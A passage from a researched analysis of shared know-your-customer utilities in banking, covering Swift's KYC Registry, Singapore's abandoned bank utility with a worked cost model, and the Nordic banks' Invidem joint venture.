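Much of Org ID's business does look like outsourcing. Thomson Reuters sold it as a managed service, with Thomson Reuters staff doing the work for the client. WatersTechnology's *Thomson Reuters Adopts Singapore Standards for KYC Service* reports that the company also adopted the Singapore banking association's standards for outsourcing contractors. When three asset managers signed up in 2017, the head of compliance at one of them, Candriam, told Thomson Reuters that Org ID carried out due diligence "on our behalf". A customer like Candriam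 benefits even if no other firm opens the file, so the split between utilities matters much less to it. But outsourcing did not save Org ID. The products Refinitiv kept were ones that a single firm can use on its own, including its World-Check screening database, its in-depth investigations of individual customers and the company data from Avox.

KYC.com is the better evidence that outsourced work could outlast a shared register. Its successor, IHS Markit KYC Services, was still trading in March 2019, according to a post now on S&P Global's website. It mainly offered reviews based on public information and a managed service adapted to each client's needs. Neither required banks to have customers in common. The company claimed that software from Encompass had cut the time its staff spent gathering data by 30 percent. Asset managers could still use the shared portal, however, to send their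 documents to several banks.

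## The SWIFT KYC Registry

Swift's registry outlasted most of the vendor utilities and is still growing. It began with a narrower task than theirs, which was to help banks check other banks. Swift opened it in December 2014 and extended it to ordinary companies five years later. Thousands of banks have joined, but the number of companies is much less clear.

When the registry launched, the 7,000 correspondent banks on Swift's network had about 1.3 million relationships, as Flanagan reported in *Swift Launches KYC Registry* (2014). That meant roughly 186 document exchanges per bank on average, often every year.

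### How a file gets from one bank to another

A Kenyan bank that wants a New York bank to handle its dollar payments first completes what Swift calls the baseline, a standard set of fields and documents. These cover the Kenyan bank's identity, ownership and management, business and clients, compliance policies, and tax status. Twelve large correspondent banks agreed on the original set. By December 2017 it had grown from 150 items to around 500 to meet the strictest regulators' demands, according to Swift's *How big is your KYC data?*. Swift also divided it into a basic and an extended level, so banks could choose how much to share.

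That expansion added a questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of thirteen global banks that writes guidance on financial crime. The group first issued the questionnaire in 2004 and updated it in 2017. Registry members can answer every question on the platform, according to Treasury Management International's *SWIFT aligns KYC Registry with updated Wolfsberg Due Diligence Questionnaire* (2017).

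Swift's staff check the file and publish it, but nobody else can open it until the Kenyan bank grants access. The New York bank sends a request, and a Kenyan bank employee with the "Granter" role, as Swift's *KYC Registry onboarding guide* calls it, approves or refuses it. The Kenyan bank grants access to individual entities, so it can admit a single branch without admitting the whole banking group. It can also revoke access later, and the registry records all activity.

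The New York bank then makes its own decision. It compares the file with its policy, rates the risk and asks for any missing information, either through the registry's messaging tool or directly. Swift considered adding risk scores to later versions, but its head of compliance services, Luc Meurant, said third parties would have to supply them.

When the Kenyan bank appoints a new chairman, it uploads the change, Swift checks it, and every bank with access receives a notice. The platform also warns the owner when a document is about to expire. Expiry is a difficulty because, according to Swift, some regulations treat certain data as valid for only three to six months, so the same file can be current for one correspondent and out of date for another.

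### What Swift checks

Swift's staff check that each bank's file is complete, up to date and correct, which includes looking for discrepancies between documents. Swift's *Transforming KYC across your banking relationships webinar FAQs*, written for companies, describes a narrower review, in which staff make sure that the data match the documents and that the documents meet the rules on content, format, validity date and language. Neither description mentions checking with the issuer that a document is genuine.

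| Part of the file | What Swift does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed facts, such as addresses and shareholders | Compares them with the documents and looks for contradictions | Every document could contain the same error |
| Documents in English, French, Spanish or Dutch | Checks the original, and the English translation if there is one | A forged document could meet all the formal rules |
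| Documents in other languages | Publishes the original unchecked and checks only an English translation, if there is one | The translation could differ from the original |
| The bank's account of its own conduct, such as staff training | Publishes it as the bank's own statement | The bank may not do what it claims |

The language rules come from Swift's *KYC Registry*, the service's main web page. They matter most for banks in countries such as China or Russia, whose official documents are rarely in any of the four languages. For a Chinese licence, correspondent banks therefore rely on Swift's check of a translation.

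Much of the file falls under the last row of the table. Swift describes KYC data as "mostly self-declared behaviour", which it cannot validate the way it can validate an address. It compares these answers to information that a bank posts on its website. Publishing them has some value, since the Kenyan bank can't tell one correspondent that it has no clients in sanctioned countries and tell another that it has a few. But a correspondent also wants to know whether the bank really checks its own customers, and consistent answers don't establish that.

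Swift has some independent evidence because it carries the banks' messages. Alongside the registry it launched an optional report, now called the Traffic Profile, which uses a bank's message traffic to show its direct and indirect correspondent relationships. An indirect or "nested" relationship exists when a third bank sends payments through the Kenyan bank's account in New York, perhaps without the New York bank knowing. According to Swift, the profile can be used to validate a bank's declared behaviour, but it does not show the value or volume of the transactions. The bank also chooses who sees the profile, so it can withhold one that looks unfavourable.

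### What Swift promises and disclaims

Swift told banks from the start that it would verify the data but they would still own it and be responsible for it, as A-Team Insight's *Swift Builds Out Financial Crime Compliance Business with KYC Data Utility* reported when the pilot began. Euromoney's *Swift reveals documentation to be included on KYC register* concluded that banks would have to double-check everything, although verifying a detail is usually easier than finding it. Meurant told Euromoney that the key was to make clear "exactly what we have and have not checked".

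Swift's later marketing is less careful. Its 2017 paper warns that a bank cannot outsource responsibility for accurate information to a third party, then tells banks that they can rely on the accuracy and validity of the registry's data. It gives three reasons: the banks upload the data themselves, Swift validates them and a date stamp shows that they are current. These are good reasons to start with the file. They would not protect a bank from its supervisor. (The paper also claims that regulators require the information to be "100% accurate", which is stricter than the reasonable measures that FATF asks for in tracing owners.)

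Swift's *Other Terms and Conditions*, a public list of contract documents for services ranging from security tokens to training, has no entry for the KYC Registry, so it does not show whether Swift caps the damages it would pay for a careless check. Swift's *Data protection policies* lists a privacy policy for the registry. That policy divides responsibility for personal data between Swift and its customers, which is a separate matter from compensation for a wrong file.

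### Membership and use

More than 20 banks had joined when the registry went live, according to WatersTechnology's *Swift's KYC Registry Goes Live*. Swift counted over 2,500 institutions after 18 months and over 4,500 banks after three years. By February 2019, nearly 5,200 of the more than 7,500 banks on the network had joined, according to Deichler's *Will SWIFT'S KYC Registry Be a Game Changer?* (2019). The registry had passed 6,000 banks by April 2021, according to Swift's *Making compliance checks easier for corporates* (2021), and 7,000 institutions by January 2024, according to its *Streamlining the KYC process for corporates* (2024). The most recent dated figure, from Swift's *KYC Registry Info sheet* (March 2026), is more than 8,000 institutions.

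Swift used pricing to encourage banks to join. A bank pays nothing to upload or share its own file, and pays only to open other institutions' files. In 2015 even those were free for banks that contributed their own file and promoted the registry to their correspondents, as WatersTechnology's *SWIFT Officially Launches KYC Registry* reports, so each new member had a reason to recruit others.

The later totals cover more kinds of institution. In 2017 Swift admitted supervised financial institutions that were not connected to its network, and it has since invited brokers, asset managers, insurers and lenders that are connected. The 8,000 members of 2026 therefore can't be compared with the 7,500 banks of 2019 to calculate a market share. Swift also gives conflicting totals on the registry's main page, with over 7,700 institutions near the top and "almost 6,000" in the FAQ.

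The number of members does not show how many files banks have published or how many their correspondents have opened. According to Swift's *Order KYC Registry*, supervised institutions outside the network can publish their own files but cannot consult anyone else's. Other members may register without finishing a file, or publish one and grant access to nobody. Swift should know how many files banks open, because it charges for them, but its announcements give the number of members instead.

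Even a high membership rate can leave many relationships uncovered, since both banks have to belong. If the 5,200 members in 2019 had been a random 69 percent of the network, both banks would have been members in about 48 percent of relationships. The real share was probably higher because the busiest banks joined. Members accounted for 75 percent of Swift's message traffic in 2017, and for more than 80 percent by the time of an interview in The Paypers' *Digital Onboarding and KYC Report 2020* (2020).

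There is also some direct evidence of use. Mark Trivedi of JPMorgan told Swift in 2021 that the bank used the registry for most of the material it had to send to others, so its staff could concentrate on the remaining requests. JPMorgan helped build the registry, so it is not a typical member, but Trivedi was describing real work that the registry replaced.

Swift says the file contains up to 90 percent of the information that correspondent banks typically require. This figure measures how much information the file supplies, rather than how much work it saves. The New York bank still has to assess that information and collect the rest, so the repeated share (the part of the check that each bank still does itself even with the file) must be larger than 10 percent.

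### Why correspondent banks were the easier market

Correspondent banks both supply files and use them. A Kenyan bank, for example, must answer questions from banks in New York and also check the banks it makes payments for. By preparing a file, it gains access to a system it can use for its own checks. A manufacturer that uploads its ownership chart doesn't get this benefit, because it has no need to read other companies' charts.

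The number of requests also differs. A correspondent bank with the average 186 exchanges a year has a strong reason to prepare one good file. The manufacturer with four banks can avoid at most three duplicate submissions, and only if all four banks accept the shared file. A multinational with dozens of subsidiaries could gain more, but it must complete a separate profile for each legal entity.

Swift's position as a cooperative helped, because the banks already owned it, used its identification codes and trusted it with their payment messages. In the interview published by The Paypers, Marie-Charlotte Henseval, who ran Swift's KYC services, also argued that a cooperative could be more patient than a commercial company seeking a specific return. That is a plausible reason the registry survived while Refinitiv and Bloomberg withdrew their products in 2019. But the registry also had an easier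 market, so its survival alone cannot show that cooperatives run utilities better.

Banks could agree on the questions more easily because the customers were alike. Almost every correspondent bank has a licence, a supervisor and an anti-money-laundering policy, and banks had used the Wolfsberg questionnaire to ask about these things for a decade before the registry opened. Meurant told Euromoney that the information was also not highly sensitive, since it mostly concerned institutions. This was only partly true, because the files name owners and senior managers, but those people already expected correspondent banks to ask about them.

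Small banks had another reason to cooperate, which was fear. Large banks were closing correspondent accounts in countries they considered risky, and a bank that loses its last correspondent can be cut off from international payments. Swift marketed the registry to small banks as a way to look transparent and cost their correspondents less. Companies are in a stronger position. In the survey by Swift and EuroFinance, over half of treasurers had cut the number of banks they used to avoid lengthy KYC, according to Swift's announcement for companies. (Swift's 2021 article reports the finding differently, as something that over half *would* do.)

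International bodies supported utilities partly because they wanted to slow these closures. riskcompliance.biz's *BCBS, CPMI, FATF and FSB welcome industry initiative facilitating correspondent banking* describes encouragement from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. Correspondent banks in a survey attributed about a fifth of terminated relationships to lack of profitability. Cheaper KYC files could help preserve such relationships, but they could do little for a bank that its correspondent considered too risky to serve at any price.

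### The opening to companies

Swift announced that companies could join the registry from late 2019 and share their files with their banks. The roughly 2,000 corporate groups connected to its network would all be eligible, according to FF News' *SWIFT to open The KYC Registry to corporates*. Deichler, writing for the Association for Financial Professionals, an American body for corporate treasurers, doubted that the registry would ease treasurers' frustrations unless it had strong standards for corporate KYC.

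Damian Glendinning, a former treasurer of the computer maker Lenovo, made the case in more detail to Deichler. He suspected that KYC between banks was much more standardized than KYC on companies, and asked how well the registry was working even for banks. He also wondered whether a bank's risk managers would accept its documents as equivalent to paper, and whether regulators would accept them as proof of an adequate check "when things go wrong". He thought banks would use the service only if companies forced them to, and so far companies had complained but not acted. He still thought the service had a better chance than most.

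Henseval replied that Swift was already working with companies and banks on a standard for corporate customers, and expected to repeat the success it had had with banks. She argued that regulators specify what a bank must collect but let the bank choose the source. All the large banks used the registry, which she took as a sign that it worked for regulators. Their use of it is reasonable evidence that supervisors tolerate the registry, but it doesn't address Glendinning's worry about what happens after a bad file leads to a penalty.

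The registry opened to companies in December 2019, after a test with 16 banks and 18 corporate groups, including BMW, Spotify and Unilever. In Euromoney's *Swift KYC registry opens to corporates*, Bart Claeys, Swift's head of KYC, argued that Swift could set standards and that its members trusted it more than they might trust a commercial venture. Rosanna Summerville of Unilever, which had helped design the format, said the company could now upload its data in one form instead of several.

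Swift produced a standard, but banks can still ask for more information. In April 2021 the registry held around 80 percent of the information required for corporate checks. Swift had said in its FAQ for companies that coverage would rise above 90 percent, as it had for correspondent banks, but its 2024 info sheet still gave the figure as "up to 80%". Swift also concedes in the FAQ that direct exchanges "will not disappear", because a bank may need extra documents depending on local rules, the customer's risk or the product the customer uses. A manufacturer with a trust and a foreign investor can expect many of those requests.

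Swift's check would not necessarily improve the quality of the manufacturer's file either. *SWIFT opens its KYC Registry to corporates*, a press release reprinted in The Asian Banker, says Swift will check companies' data "for completeness". The webinar FAQ adds that data and documents must agree. In the earlier example, Ms Keller has sold her stake to Mr Moreau, but an ownership chart and a shareholder list that both still name her would agree with each other and could pass the check.

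There seems to be no public count of the companies that have joined. In April 2021 a Swift product manager said in an article that growth had exceeded expectations, but the article gives a figure only for banks, with over 50 banking groups using the registry with corporate customers. The 2024 info sheet names a few companies that helped build the service, including BMW and Booking.com, but gives no total. Its figure of 7,000 institutions covers users of the wider registry and doesn't show how many companies take part.

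The same 2021 article suggests two reasons why companies hesitated. Some feared that a new compliance service would not last, which was sensible after the closures of 2019. Others, according to Andre Duesterhus of Deutsche Bank, had not realized that they could use the registry. Swift's ordering page may add to the confusion. It states that network users other than supervised financial institutions cannot contribute profiles, which contradicts the offer to companies.

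Swift has also deliberately kept the corporate service small. A group needs at least one Swift code to register, and can then add subsidiaries that have none. In 2020 Henseval hoped to admit companies outside the network over time, but according to the FAQ, Swift will first assess adoption among those already connected. Even if all 2,000 groups eligible in 2019 joined, most of a large bank's business customers would still not be in the registry.

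The Paypers' *Kybix launches AI-powered KYB data exchange* describes a new service, backed by the securities settlement company Euroclear, that also promises to reduce repeated information requests to multinationals. It will face the same difficulty with banks' differing requirements. AMLA's common data fields may help within the European Union because a regulator, unlike Swift, can give banks orders.

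## Singapore's shelved banking KYC utility

Singapore tried to build a single utility that would do most of the KYC work on ordinary customers for several competing banks, which Swift had not attempted. The project had advantages that the vendors of the mid-2010s lacked. The banks worked on one design instead of splitting among three, the regulator took part, and the government already held verified data on residents. The project still stopped in November 2018, before the utility opened, because it would have cost the banks more than it saved them.

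### From the 2017 plan to the pause

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had an earlier and simpler plan. Finextra's *MAS to roll out national KYC utility for Singapore* describes a two-bank pilot that MAS ran with the Ministry of Finance and GovTech, the government's technology agency. MAS wanted to give banks verified facts about their customers from one official source. Mohanty, an MAS official, said other firms could use that source for "basic KYC" once it was ready. MAS would need the industry's help with a possible later stage, "KYC++", which would draw inferences from the data.

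The banks' joint project became public in July 2017, when Chua Kim Leng of MAS spoke at the financial crime seminar of the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS). OpenGov Asia reported him as saying that a number of banks had come together to build a utility and that MAS was working closely with them. He did not name the banks. WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore Banks, Regulator Join Forces On New KYC Venture* notes that Singapore had recently expelled two private banks, BSI and Falcon, over transactions linked to 1Malaysia Development Berhad, a scandal-hit Malaysian state fund.

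Chua expected the utility to raise KYC standards across the participating banks. That aim can conflict with saving money. If a bank has been accepting a photocopied shareholder list and the utility requires an official extract, the bank gets a better file but may pay more for it than for its own check.

Ravi Menon, who ran MAS, gave more detail that November in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0* (2017). The utility would handle KYC "end-to-end". It would centralise tasks such as identifying and verifying customers through MyInfo (a government service that holds verified personal data), collecting and validating documents, and screening names against sanctions lists and blacklists. A pilot of MyInfo with several banks had already cut application times by as much as 80 percent. Menon hoped the utility would be in place in 2018.

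MyInfo had become a success by the time Menon spoke again on 12 November 2018. More than 20 financial institutions used it for over 110 services, and customers who consented could open an account online at once. Companies were "far more complex", Menon (2018) said in *Singapore FinTech*. For example, MyInfo could confirm who a company's local director was, but not who owned a holding company abroad.

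Menon said the project had made good progress in harmonising the banks' KYC systems and connecting the utility to them, but "the economics did not work out". He called the decision a pause and, a few sentences later, a failure. Asian Private Banker's *MAS “has not succeeded” in building KYC utility* quotes him as saying the cost had "exceeded expectations".

### What the after-action report found

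ABS published a report on the project within days. According to Regulation Asia, the report covers the main design decisions, achievements, challenges and lessons. That makes it much more informative than the explanations Refinitiv and Bloomberg gave when they withdrew their products.

In the FAQ that accompanies the report, ABS counts the collaboration itself as the biggest achievement. The companies' registry, the financial regulators and those responsible for the government's data infrastructure planned together how to match official data to each bank's requirements. The biggest lesson was that bringing different banks together is "challenging and expensive". The utility was designed to cover the whole process for every type of client, which made this harder.

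The participants also had "widely divergent" needs, and the project took longer and needed more stakeholder management than they had anticipated, according to Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*. This is compatible with Menon's remark about good progress, because banks can agree on a common process but take too long to do so and end up with an expensive design.

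Part of the expense came from the banks' own computer systems. IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility* reports that the banks were at "various stages of sophistication" and that connecting them would have taken more than a third of the project's costs. Suppose one bank stores each owner's name and percentage in separate database fields, while another keeps ownership charts as scanned documents. The first bank can load the utility's file almost directly, but the second has to build a new database first or pay staff to copy the file by hand, which uses up some of the saving.

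The report also criticises the order in which the designers made decisions. According to IBS Intelligence, the report says they gave priority to "a highly ambitious ideal" and might have done better to weigh features against their price more flexibly. They apparently decided what the utility should do before they knew what each feature would cost, and then found it hard to remove the expensive ones.

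In the IBS Intelligence article, written as advice for the Nordic banks then planning their own utility, Wayne Johnson argues that the Singapore project failed mainly because of the cost of fitting an inflexible product into each bank's established process. Johnson runs Encompass, which sells flexible KYC software, so he has a commercial interest in this explanation. Integration was clearly a large cost, but most of the money would have been spent on other things, and the report attributes the failure at least as much to the ambition of the design.

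Neither Menon's speech nor the FAQ mentions liability or data-protection law as a reason for stopping. Liability may still have mattered indirectly, because a bank that fears a penalty for the utility's mistakes will repeat some of the utility's checks, which reduces the saving.

ABS recommended trying again with a smaller project, a narrower group of customers, a different design or better technology. It also invited proposals with a costed business case. McKinsey similarly warns against building for a whole industry before the concept has worked on a smaller scale.

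### The blockchain prototype

A separate group had tested a smaller system in Singapore the year before. The consultancy KPMG and a software company, Bluzelle Networks, built a prototype with three banks (HSBC, OCBC and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group) and the country's media and communications regulator, and tested it between February and May 2017. The banks and the regulator announced the result that autumn and claimed to be the first consortium in Southeast Asia to complete such a test, according to East & Partners' *Proof of concept “blockchain for KYC” completed in Singapore* (2017).

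The prototype used a blockchain, a record that several organisations hold jointly and none can alter unnoticed. KPMG's *Could blockchain be the foundation of a viable KYC utility?* describes how it worked. A bank that needed to check a customer first searched the shared platform. If another bank had already entered the customer's details, the platform released them with the customer's consent. An outside source then checked the details, and the platform stored the result for the next bank. The platform also logged every action and permission.

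The software passed MAS's tests, including those for speed and the number of transactions it could handle at once. It stayed stable at high volumes, kept out users without the right codes and resisted tampering. KPMG also reported that the platform could save an estimated 25 to 50 percent of costs by reducing duplication and providing a clear audit trail.

A few months of testing can show whether software is fast and secure, but not what ten banks will spend over five years. KPMG does not explain how it arrived at its estimated range, or whether the range allows for the cost of building the platform and connecting it to the banks' existing systems. In the larger project, connecting to the banks' systems took more than a third of the budget.

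KPMG acknowledges other gaps. Before using such a platform, banks would have to agree at least on which data they required. They would still have to screen and monitor their customers and validate the information they received in line with the regulations. Privacy law had not obstructed the test in Singapore but could be an obstacle elsewhere. Large banks might also object to handing their files to new competitors, a worry KPMG had heard in the Nordic countries.

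A tamper-proof record can also be wrong from the start. If the manufacturer's file still names Ms Keller instead of Mr Moreau, a blockchain would record who entered her name, when, and who checked it. That would help an investigator later, but the next bank would not learn from it that Moreau is now an owner.

### When a utility pays for itself

A short formula shows how a utility can reduce duplicate work, as KPMG expected, and still lose money, as Menon reported:

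Yearly saving = K·c·m·(1 − r) − K·u − (F + n·I)/T

The values below are invented round numbers to make the sum easy to follow.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Customers in the utility | 50,000 |
| c | Yearly cost of one bank's own check on one customer | $1,000 |
| m | Member banks that each customer uses, on average | 2 |
| r | Repeated share, the part of the check that each bank still does itself | 0.2 |
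| u | Yearly cost to the utility of one customer's file | $1,000 |
| F | Cost of building the utility | $90 million |
| n | Member banks | 10 |
| I | Cost of connecting one bank's systems | $6 million |
| T | Years over which the banks spread the set-up costs | 5 |

Without a utility, the banks spend $100 million a year checking 50,000 customers twice each at $1,000 a check. The utility saves them 80 percent of that, or $80 million a year, but costs $50 million a year to run. Building it costs $90 million and connecting ten banks costs $60 million, which together come to $30 million a year over five years. The running and set-up costs equal the savings, so the banks gain nothing.

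Small changes in these values move the result a long way.

| Change | Work the banks avoid | Running cost | Set-up cost per year | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | $50m | $30m | $0 |
| Banks repeat 30 percent of the check instead of 20 | $70m | $50m | $30m | −$10m |
| Customers use three member banks instead of two | $120m | $50m | $30m | +$40m |
| Connecting the banks costs nothing | $80m | $50m | $18m | +$12m |
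| Banks spread the set-up costs over ten years | $80m | $50m | $15m | +$15m |

In this example, every ten percentage points of repeated work cost the banks $10 million a year. Even free integration would save only $12 million, which would not make up for banks repeating a third of the check. The starting value of 0.2 for the repeated share is also optimistic. KPMG estimates that up to 80 percent of KYC effort goes into gathering and processing information, and the rest into assessing and monitoring it. A bank would reach a repeated share of 0.2 only if the utility took over all the gathering and processing and the bank never rechecked any of it.

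A prototype can support an honest forecast of large savings for a project that is not worth building. In the example, the utility saves the banks $30 million of the $100 million they now spend, before set-up costs. That 30 percent saving is within KPMG's range, but it is only equal to the set-up costs, so the banks gain nothing. At 25 percent they would lose $5 million a year, and at 50 percent they would gain $20 million.

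The number of banks per customer matters most, because the utility prepares a file once however many banks use it. For a customer with only one member bank, the utility spends $1,000 to save that bank $800. A file used by two banks saves $1,600, and one used by four, like the manufacturer's, saves $3,200. The average file must save $1,600 to cover the set-up costs as well.

This gives some support to ABS's advice to choose a narrower group of customers. Suppose half of the 50,000 customers use one member bank and the other half use three, so the average is still two. If the utility leaves out the single-bank customers, it gives up $20 million of savings but avoids $25 million of running costs, and the banks gain $5 million a year instead of breaking even. The improvement is modest because the same set-up costs are spread over fewer customers. It would be larger if a smaller utility were also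 cheaper to build.

Standard Chartered's *How to make onboarding new Customers simpler, faster and better* (2019) suggests a different way to narrow the project. The bank sees the most obvious gains in establishing the identity of simple, low-risk customers, since every bank does this in much the same way. The repeated share should indeed be low for these customers, but a small company with one owner is cheap to check and may well have only one bank, so there is less duplicate work to remove. Standard Chartered also proposes specialised utilities for customers who pose a particular kind of risk and need accounts at several banks. By this arithmetic, those utilities look more promising, provided the banks can agree on a standard.

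A utility that saves the banks money as a group can still cost some of them more than it saves them. Suppose the ten banks have 10,000 of these customers each and split the yearly cost of $80 million equally, at $8 million each. A bank that has already automated its checks and spends only $600 on each customer would avoid $4.8 million of work, for a net loss of $3.2 million a year. A bank with old systems that spends $1,400 per customer would have a net gain of $3.2 million. Standard Chartered calls cost a "true stumbling block" for this reason, especially where banks have invested in their own digital systems. The group could charge the efficient bank less, but the others would then have to pay more.

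Connecting to the utility may not be worthwhile for a small bank. Adding an eleventh bank would cost $6 million, or $1.2 million a year. The bank would avoid $800 of work on each customer already in the utility, so it would need 1,500 such customers to justify the connection. A smaller bank would do better to read the files through a web page, without connecting its own systems, and copy some data by hand.

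The formula leaves out benefits that are hard to price, such as less paperwork for customers and better checks at weak banks. MAS cared about both, and a government could reasonably pay for them, but the banks judged the project by their own costs and savings. ABS's FAQ gives no amounts, so the formula can explain how such a project fails but not which value was decisive in Singapore.

### The restart

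On 13 November 2019, a year after the pause, Menon said that MAS was "taking another crack at" the KYC project, as East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project* (2019) reports. He was speaking in Singapore at the launch of a research centre belonging to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The centre would work on public systems for identity, consent and data sharing, and Menon hoped the KYC project could fit in with that work. He gave no design or budget in his reported remarks.

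No shared KYC utility for Singapore's banks appears to have opened since. The country has instead dealt with parts of the problem separately. To ease company paperwork, the government introduced MyInfo Business, a data-sharing service that Cher describes in *Corporate paperwork to get easier with data-sharing service MyInfo Business*. His example is the owner of a technology company who spent more than a week trying to open a corporate account, mostly carrying documents to the branch and waiting for staff to verify them. A service like this removes some duplication without a utility, because each bank can get the same official facts directly.

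Another part of the problem was that criminals could exploit gaps in what each bank knew. On 1 April 2024 Singapore launched COSMIC, which MAS (2024) describes as the first centralised platform for financial institutions to share customer information to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. MAS developed it with six large commercial banks, and a new law sets out when and how they may share information about a customer's risk, according to Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform*. COSMIC pools warnings about customers, so the manufacturer still has to send its ownership chart to four banks.

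Slow checks remain a problem, at least for wealthy clients. Private banks in Singapore take a median of five to six weeks to open an account, according to ABS's *Singapore Private Banking Industry Group to Enhance Customer Onboarding Processes* (2026). The industry has promised to cut this to less than a month for most clients by the end of 2026. A working group co-chaired by MAS has issued tips for improving each bank's process, and case studies and staff training will follow. The announcement does not propose a shared utility.

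### How cheaper checks change the sum

Banks can now buy software that does much of what the Singapore utility was supposed to do. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, is adopting such a system in Hong Kong from a vendor called Know Your Customer. The system retrieves official company documents instantly and maps complex ownership automatically across more than 140 jurisdictions, according to RegTech Analyst's *DBS Hong Kong, Know Your Customer enhance SME digital onboarding*. If a bank can trace a manufacturer's foreign holding company in minutes, it has less reason to pay a utility for the same information.

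A utility can use the same software, so automation lowers both c and u. There is little public evidence on how far either has fallen. The table below assumes automation halves both and keeps the other invented values unchanged except where noted.

| What becomes half as expensive | Work the banks avoid | Running cost | Set-up cost per year | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80m | $50m | $30m | $0 |
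| The banks' checks and the utility's files | $40m | $25m | $30m | −$15m |
| Only the banks' checks | $40m | $50m | $30m | −$40m |
| Only the utility's files | $80m | $25m | $30m | +$25m |
| Everything, including set-up | $40m | $25m | $15m | $0 |

When both kinds of check become cheaper, the yearly saving before set-up costs shrinks from $30 million to $15 million, but the banks still pay $30 million a year for building and connecting the utility. Automation therefore weakens the case for sharing unless it makes the set-up cheaper too. It might, because modern software can convert data between banks' formats with less custom work. Automation is less likely to shorten the negotiations between banks with different needs, which also held up the Singapore project.

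Automation may also raise the repeated share. Suppose a $1,000 check consists of $800 for gathering information and $200 for judging it, and software halves only the cost of gathering. The check now costs $600, and judgement makes up a third of that, up from a fifth. Singapore's private banks show signs of this pattern. Li reports in *Singapore’s four-week onboarding push puts AI and KYC hiring in focus* (2026) that the push for faster account opening is increasing both the use of artificial intelligence and the demand for experienced KYC staff.

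By early 2025, only 1 percent of banks in Singapore had automated most of their KYC work, according to Fenergo's *Singapore banks grapple with client exodus amid record high KYC failures* (2025). Fenergo sells KYC automation software, so it benefits from making banks look behind, but even if the true figure were much higher, most checks would still be partly manual. A utility proposed today could therefore show large savings against banks' current spending. But its members would pay for it over five years or more, so the fairer comparison is with what their own checks will cost by then.

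## Invidem, the Nordic banks' joint venture

Six large Nordic banks (Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank) founded a company, later named Invidem, that collected and checked information about large and medium-sized Nordic companies and sold it to banks. This was a smaller task than the one Singapore's banks had attempted shortly before, which was to cover the whole KYC process for every type of client. Unlike Singapore's utility, Invidem opened, and it started selling in September 2021, but by the end of 2023 Swedbank valued its one-sixth share at zero.

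### Why the banks wanted it

One motive was to save money. GlobalCapital's *Nordic banks join forces to tackle KYC needs*, which counted only five banks, presented the venture as the kind of shared infrastructure banks need to cut costs. Reports on the six-bank version put more emphasis on fighting crime. PYMNTS's *Six Nordic Banks Team To Take On AML Issues*, citing Reuters, described a customer-checking centre that would help combat money laundering and improve the reputation of the region's banks. The law firm Willkie's client note *Nordic banks collaborate to offer KYC services* (2019) attributed the venture largely to money-laundering problems that had come to light at several of the owners since 2018.

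The best-known case was Danske's Estonian branch, which, according to Vixio, had laundered the proceeds of crime for Russian oligarchs. Invidem could have done little about such customers, because it covered companies based in the Nordic region. The scandals affected Nordic companies indirectly, as their banks sent them more requests for information, and more complicated ones. Invidem addressed that problem much more directly than it addressed money laundering.

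Some companies had as many as three full-time employees supplying KYC documents to their banks, according to a survey of treasurers by Swift and EuroFinance cited in S&P Global's *Nordic banks' agreement on one KYC standard a 'unique advantage'*. Marit Bø Bornstein, who became Invidem's chief executive in March 2020, told S&P Global that several companies asked her almost every week when the service would be ready.

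### Merger clearance and a late launch

The six banks needed the European Commission's approval under EU merger rules because they would jointly control the new company. They notified the Commission on 17 May 2019, and it cleared the venture on 13 June (European Commission, *Case M.8934*, 2019). The Commission used a simplified procedure for joint ventures with little or no business in Europe, meaning less than €100 million in turnover and in assets.

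The two-page decision does not analyse the information that six competitors would pass through a company they all owned. The Commission did not object to the joint ownership, but the ordinary rules against competitors exchanging sensitive information still applied to the company's work. A year later Bornstein named EU competition law as one of the limits on the data Invidem could handle. Other banks that want to own a utility together can therefore expect merger review to be easier than complying with the rules on information exchange, at least if the utility is small.

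The owners announced the company on 5 July 2019 in Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019). Each would invest the same amount, the company would be autonomous, and its first commercial launch was planned for 2020. Fredrik Millde, its interim chief executive, said the banks had worked on a common standard and "explored alternatives for a future digital solution". They had apparently not yet chosen the software for the 2020 launch.

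Invidem named its suppliers in 2020. Encompass, whose head had publicly advised the Nordic banks on lessons from Singapore, would gather data automatically, and iMeta would provide the core system for managing the files, according to Finextra's *Nordic KYC utility selects technology partners*. By then the six owners were testing the service, and Invidem had moved the launch to the first half of 2021. It missed that date too and opened in September. RegTech Analyst's *Invidem launches KYC services in the Nordics* quotes Bornstein as saying that the road to launch "has not been easy".

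### What Invidem sold

Bornstein compared Invidem to a clearing house for KYC information. It bought data that came from company registration offices and stock exchanges, asked the companies themselves for the rest, verified the result and sold it to banks in a standard package. Each company decided which banks could see its file.

Suppose the manufacturer is Swedish and has accounts with Nordea and DNB. Invidem could take its registration number, address and directors from official sources. It would have to ask the manufacturer for anything those sources lacked, such as who benefits from the family trust. It would then check everything against the common standard and offer both banks the same file, with a record of how it had verified each item. The manufacturer would supply its information once and review it periodically.

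Invidem called this information "generic", meaning facts that any bank would need whatever it thought of the customer. Bornstein expected to sell the files to other Nordic banks, and later perhaps to insurers and law firms, which also have to check their customers. Invidem at first covered only companies big enough to have several banks, but she thought it might eventually cover private banking clients too.

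### One standard for six banks and four countries

A standard package requires banks to agree on what it contains. Bornstein told S&P Global that the four Nordic countries each interpreted the rules differently and that "each and every bank asks the KYC questions in their way". EU anti-money-laundering law at the time consisted mainly of directives, which each country writes into its own law, so some variation was unavoidable, and the banks' own habits added more. A bank that operates in all four countries might use four versions of its questionnaire, so six such banks could have 24.

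The owners agreed on a standard with more than 200 data points. That was a fairly long list for a first version, since Swift's registry had started with 150.

The length of the standard would depend on whether the banks included every question that any of them asked or only the questions they all asked. Suppose each of the six banks asks a company 100 questions, of which 80 are common to all six and 20 are unique to that bank. A standard that includes every question has 200 (80 plus six times 20). The table shows how many questions a company would answer under each arrangement, based on these invented numbers.

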